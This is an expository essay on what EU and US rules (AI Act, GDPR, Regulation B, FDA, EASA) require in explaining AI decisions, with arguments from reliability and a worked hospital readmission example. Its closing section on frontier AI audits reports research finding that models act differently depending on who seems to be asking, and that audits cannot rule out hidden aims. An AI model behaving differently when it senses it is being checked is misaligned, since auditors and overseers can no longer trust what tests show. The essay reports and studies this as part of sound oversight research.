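The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its main requirements concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as credit scoring. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs outside assessment under a product law listed in Annex I. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer.

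The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the law as amended, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This may not require knowing how the model works. Suppose the readmission model gives a patient a score of 0.3. A hospital could interpret the score correctly if it knew that about 30% of patients with this score return within thirty days, even if it had no idea how the model arrived at the number. A stricter reader could object that nobody can interpret an output without knowing what it depends on, and the wording allows either reading.

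The rest of the article is mostly about documentation. Every provider's instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must describe the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. Adding heatmaps does not necessarily make oversight effective, and the experiments with clinicians suggest that some explanations would increase over-reliance.

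Neither article applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by its starting date will have to comply only if its design later changes significantly. If a company sells the first copy of a diagnostic model in July 2028, it can go on selling identical copies to new hospitals without meeting either article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Commission can relax the requirements for products whose own laws give at least equal protection.

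The Act also gives people the right, under the European Commission's *Article 86*, to ask a deployer to explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must significantly affect them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank might explain that a model produced a score, that an employee reviewed it, and that missed payments were the main reason for the refusal. The bank can give this explanation without understanding the model's parameters, but if the reason came from the model, someone needs a faithful way to identify it.

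This right covers most of the uses in Annex III. It does not cover products that are high-risk only under Annex I, so patients generally could not use it to question a diagnostic device. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the July regulation postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before December 2027. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organization BEUC asks for guidelines that would make deployers offer explanations without being asked, and for a way to complain when they don't.

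### A refused phone contract in Vienna

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organization makes a significant decision about them by purely automated means. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

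A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which made a court in Vienna suspect that the agency's information was false.

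The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges of data that produce the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to supply other scores from the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that lets CK understand which of her data it used. It can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data would have changed the result.

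The Court therefore requires explanations to be faithful and intelligible, but does not require the model to be transparent. Even with an opaque model, the agency could alter CK's data, run the model again and tell her, for instance, that she would have passed with an address in another district. (This example is invented, since the judgment does not reveal what lowered her score.) Such a statement can be exactly true of the model, and it would give CK something to dispute. A company that used a simple additive model but sent customers only a long formula could fail to meet the Court's requirement.

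CK might still be unable to tell whether an explanation was faithful. If the agency claims that the details are trade secrets, it has to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the judges rejected such a general exclusion. An authority with these details could check the explanation against the model, which few customers could do themselves.

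The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. But in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court counted a credit score as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The right would normally not apply when a physician considers a model's advice and then decides independently.

### American rules for lenders

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary suggests giving no more than four reasons and does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

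The commentary also accepts more than one way of picking the reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below all applicants. These methods can give different answers, as some invented scores show:

| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt compared with credit limit | 20 | 35 | 22 |
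| Length of credit history | 25 | 30 | 40 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant lost 15 points on debt and 5 on credit history, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she lost 2 points on debt and 15 on credit history, which makes credit history the main reason. Both reasons are true, but they depend on the baseline, as Shapley values do. If she wants to know what to change, the comparison with people who just passed is probably more useful, but it does not tell her how much she would have to reduce her debt.

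These scores come from an additive model, so the lender can read off the points. With a neural network, the lender would need feature attribution or another post-hoc method to find the main reasons. Of the rules discussed here, Regulation B therefore comes closest to requiring a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model's output.

Bank supervisors are more interested in whether a model works. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three agencies issued in April to replace guidance from 2011, recommends that banks check a model's design, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep monitoring it. When a bank cannot easily evaluate the theory behind a model, it can check the design with interpretability measures or by comparing the model with others. According to the guidance, even a sound and accurate model carries a high risk if people misapply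 it, and a bank should consider further analysis before using a model beyond its original purpose.

The guidance is not enforceable, is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and excludes generative AI and AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three agencies, announced a plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including those systems. It also withdrew 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Regulation B is separate, so a bank whose risk managers approved a credit model based on its performance would still have to give reasons to each person it turned down.

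### Medical devices and aircraft

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices for safety and effectiveness. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its data, to test the model on cases that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients, and to report results for relevant subgroups. Manufacturers may include explanations, but the draft does not make them a general condition of approval. In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published transparency principles, which recommend telling users how a device reaches its results when that information is available.

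Explanations matter more for software that the FDA does not review. US law exempts some programs that advise health professionals if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the program. An explanation can therefore help a product avoid review, although software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption. The exemption makes sense if professionals can check the basis, which was easier with MYCIN's rules than it is with a language model's rationale.

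The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) puts more emphasis on explanations. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes between what pilots and other users need during operation and what developers, certifiers and accident investigators need at other times. Because a pilot may have only seconds, developers should work out which outputs need an explanation, how detailed it should be and when it should appear. Accident investigators, who have months, need recorded data.

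EASA also wants evidence about the training data, the training process and the model's behaviour on new inputs. Engineers can trace each part of ordinary flight software back to a written requirement, but they can't do this with a network's parameters. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aircraft, but according to the European Union's July regulation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

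The table compares what each rule asks for.

| Rule | Explanation of one output or decision | Documentation | Evidence of performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Where applicable | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR right to an explanation | Yes | No | No |
| Regulation B on refusals | Main reasons | No | No |
| US guidance on bank models | No | Recommended | Recommended |
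| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Optional | Yes | Yes |
| EASA concept paper | Where users need one | Yes | Yes |

The rules that require reasons protect individuals after a decision. The rules on whether an organization may sell or use a model rely mostly on documents and test results, although explanations also have a substantial role in aviation.

### The argument from reliability

The philosopher Alex John London defends this reliance on testing in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they use lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Experience and trials justified both uses by showing that the drugs worked. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and that plausible theories about why a treatment should work have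 often been wrong. In such a field, explaining a result can matter less than being able to produce and verify it. Doctors who insisted on explanations could choose a less accurate model over a more accurate one because its explanation seemed more plausible.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* that people are justified in trusting a model's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. They list four sources of evidence of reliability: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They doubt that transparency can replace this evidence, because if a second algorithm explains the first, people need a reason to trust the second one too.

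Two other papers from 2021 focus on the weaknesses of explanations. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model gives people a false sense of understanding. The explanation comes from a separate, simpler calculation and may change a lot when the input changes slightly. They want regulators to focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials where appropriate, rather than require explainability.

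Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reach a similar conclusion in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Like Rudin, they object that a heatmap may show where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. They instead recommend thorough validation inside and outside the hospital that supplied the data. But they think explanations can still help developers and auditors examine a model's general behaviour.

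### Moving a tested model to a second hospital

Suppose the readmission model has succeeded in a trial at the first hospital. Nurses phoned the patients it flagged, and fewer patients returned than in a comparison group. The second hospital, where ward 7 is the maternity ward, now wants to use it.

London's comparison with drugs supports the model's use at the first hospital. Aspirin also works at the second hospital because patients' bodies are much the same in both places, so doctors' not knowing the mechanism does little harm. But the readmission model depends on how the first hospital uses its wards. If the second hospital doesn't know this, it can't judge whether the trial applies to its own patients. London recommended limiting such models to tasks for which tests have shown them to be accurate. For that recommendation to cover this case, regulators would have to treat the same task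 at another hospital as a new one, at least until somebody had tested the model there.

A local test can be fairly cheap. The hospital can run the model for a couple of months without showing anyone its outputs, then check which patients returned. Suppose the model was 80% accurate at the first hospital, and this hospital tests it on 400 patients. The model flags all 20 new mothers in the group, but none of them returns. It is correct for 80% of the other 380 patients, or 304, so its overall accuracy is 304 out of 400, or 76%.

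The drop is only four points, about the size of the sampling error, so the hospital might approve the model. If it calculated accuracy for each ward, it would find that the model was wrong about all 20 patients in ward 7. Testing is enough to catch this fault if someone thinks to break down the results by ward. A glance at the model's weights would have given the hospital a reason to do this, and could have exposed the problem before the test began.

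The move to a new hospital is a bigger problem for Durán and Jongsma. The model counts as reliable if its process is described as "predicting readmission at the first hospital", but as unreliable if it is described as "predicting readmission for new mothers". Philosophers call this the generality problem, and have long raised it against theories that base knowledge on reliability. The same prediction belongs to many types of process, some reliable and some not, so defenders of these theories have to specify which type counts.

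People have to know which differences between hospitals affect the model. They can find out by testing it under many conditions or by learning which features it uses. Durán and Jongsma's list allows for both, since it includes expert knowledge as a source of evidence. In their theory, knowledge of the model is evidence of reliability, so interpretability still matters. That seems right, but a record of success at the first hospital should count for much less when conditions differ.

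Babic, Ghassemi and their colleagues are right that a plausible but unfaithful explanation could mislead the second hospital. However, a SHAP chart with "ward 7" as its longest bar would probably make a nurse suspicious at once, so their argument is stronger for images than for tables with named features. Their argument also fits what Jabbour and colleagues found with heatmaps of biased models. It is a good reason not to require explanations for every patient, but a much weaker reason to let developers skip looking at how the model works.

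The rules would not necessarily catch the fault either. Article 13 would require the provider to warn only about known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, so a provider who had never noticed the ward number would probably not mention it. Article 14 might help more, since a midwife who could override the model might notice that it was flagging healthy women. FDA approval covers a device's intended use nationwide, so it does not depend on a separate test at each hospital that buys it.

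### Faults that survive local tests

The stronger objection to relying on performance is that even a local test would miss some faults. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia model, for example, does harm only once a hospital acts on the prediction and withholds the treatment that made it true.

"Tested performance" often refers to either of two kinds of evidence. One is accuracy on past or unseen outputs, which cannot reveal the asthma fault. The other is a trial in which doctors act on the model's advice and researchers compare what happens to patients. London's comparison with drugs supports the second kind, since a drug trial measures the effect of giving the drug. A trial of the model could reveal the fault, but perhaps only after some patients were harmed, and a small trial with few asthmatics might miss it. An expert who read the model's terms could find the fault without endangering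 anyone.

This is a good reason for accrediting bodies to ask what a model has learned, at least where people's actions will change the conditions behind its predictions. It does not show that an explanation should be enough for approval. People missed many of the faults that researchers planted in models, even when they had explanations. A trial also tests a model only under the conditions at the time. The first hospital could move its frail patients to another ward a year later, and the model would fail there too, so somebody has to keep comparing its outputs with what happens.

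### Reasons owed to the person refused

The other objection applies even to a very accurate model. Suppose the second hospital repairs the model until it is 90% accurate, then uses it to decide which patients get home visits from a nurse. An elderly man is refused, asks why, and is told that the model is right 90% of the time. That may be a good reason for the hospital to use the model, but it does not answer his question, because his case could be among the 10% that the model gets wrong.

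Perhaps his record lists him as living with his wife, who died last month. A trial of the model might never reveal this, because the model is working as intended and the mistake is in his record. If the hospital tells him that he would have qualified had he lived alone, he can quickly correct the record. CK was in much the same position. Knowing how well the agency's scores predict unpaid bills would not have helped her find out why it had rejected her, or whether it had her details right.

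Someone can accept both the argument from reliability and this duty to give reasons. The argument is about whether a doctor or hospital is justified in relying on a model, while the duty is about what an institution owes a person it turns down. The patient who takes aspirin has not been refused anything, so London's example does not settle what the hospital owes this man.

As in CK's case, the hospital must give a faithful answer but does not need a transparent model. That duty seems weaker when a model only helps a doctor interpret a scan and nobody is denied anything. Patients then mainly need a correct diagnosis, and may reasonably care more about the model's error rate than about the reasons for its output.

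### What auditors of frontier AI can certify

Some people want independent auditors to check the most capable language models and the companies that build them. There is no standard yet for a rigorous audit, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026). With enough access, auditors could certify fairly narrow facts, for example that a particular version of a model got certain results on certain tests, or that a company followed its own safety procedures. They can't certify that the model has no hidden aims, or that it will behave in ordinary use as it did in the tests.

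A model may also behave differently in an audit than in ordinary use. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models behave differently on the same task depending on who seems to be asking. The models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. The effects were small on average, but they are harder to spot in newer models, whose written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognized the user.

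Auditors' access and independence are also in dispute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of a company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that reserving a right to redact would defeat the purpose, and that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become too friendly to criticize it. He also argued that auditors need access to people more than to documents.

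Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when the model has no sign that it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, doubts that sampling ordinary conversations is enough, because it would not reveal new problems before they happen.
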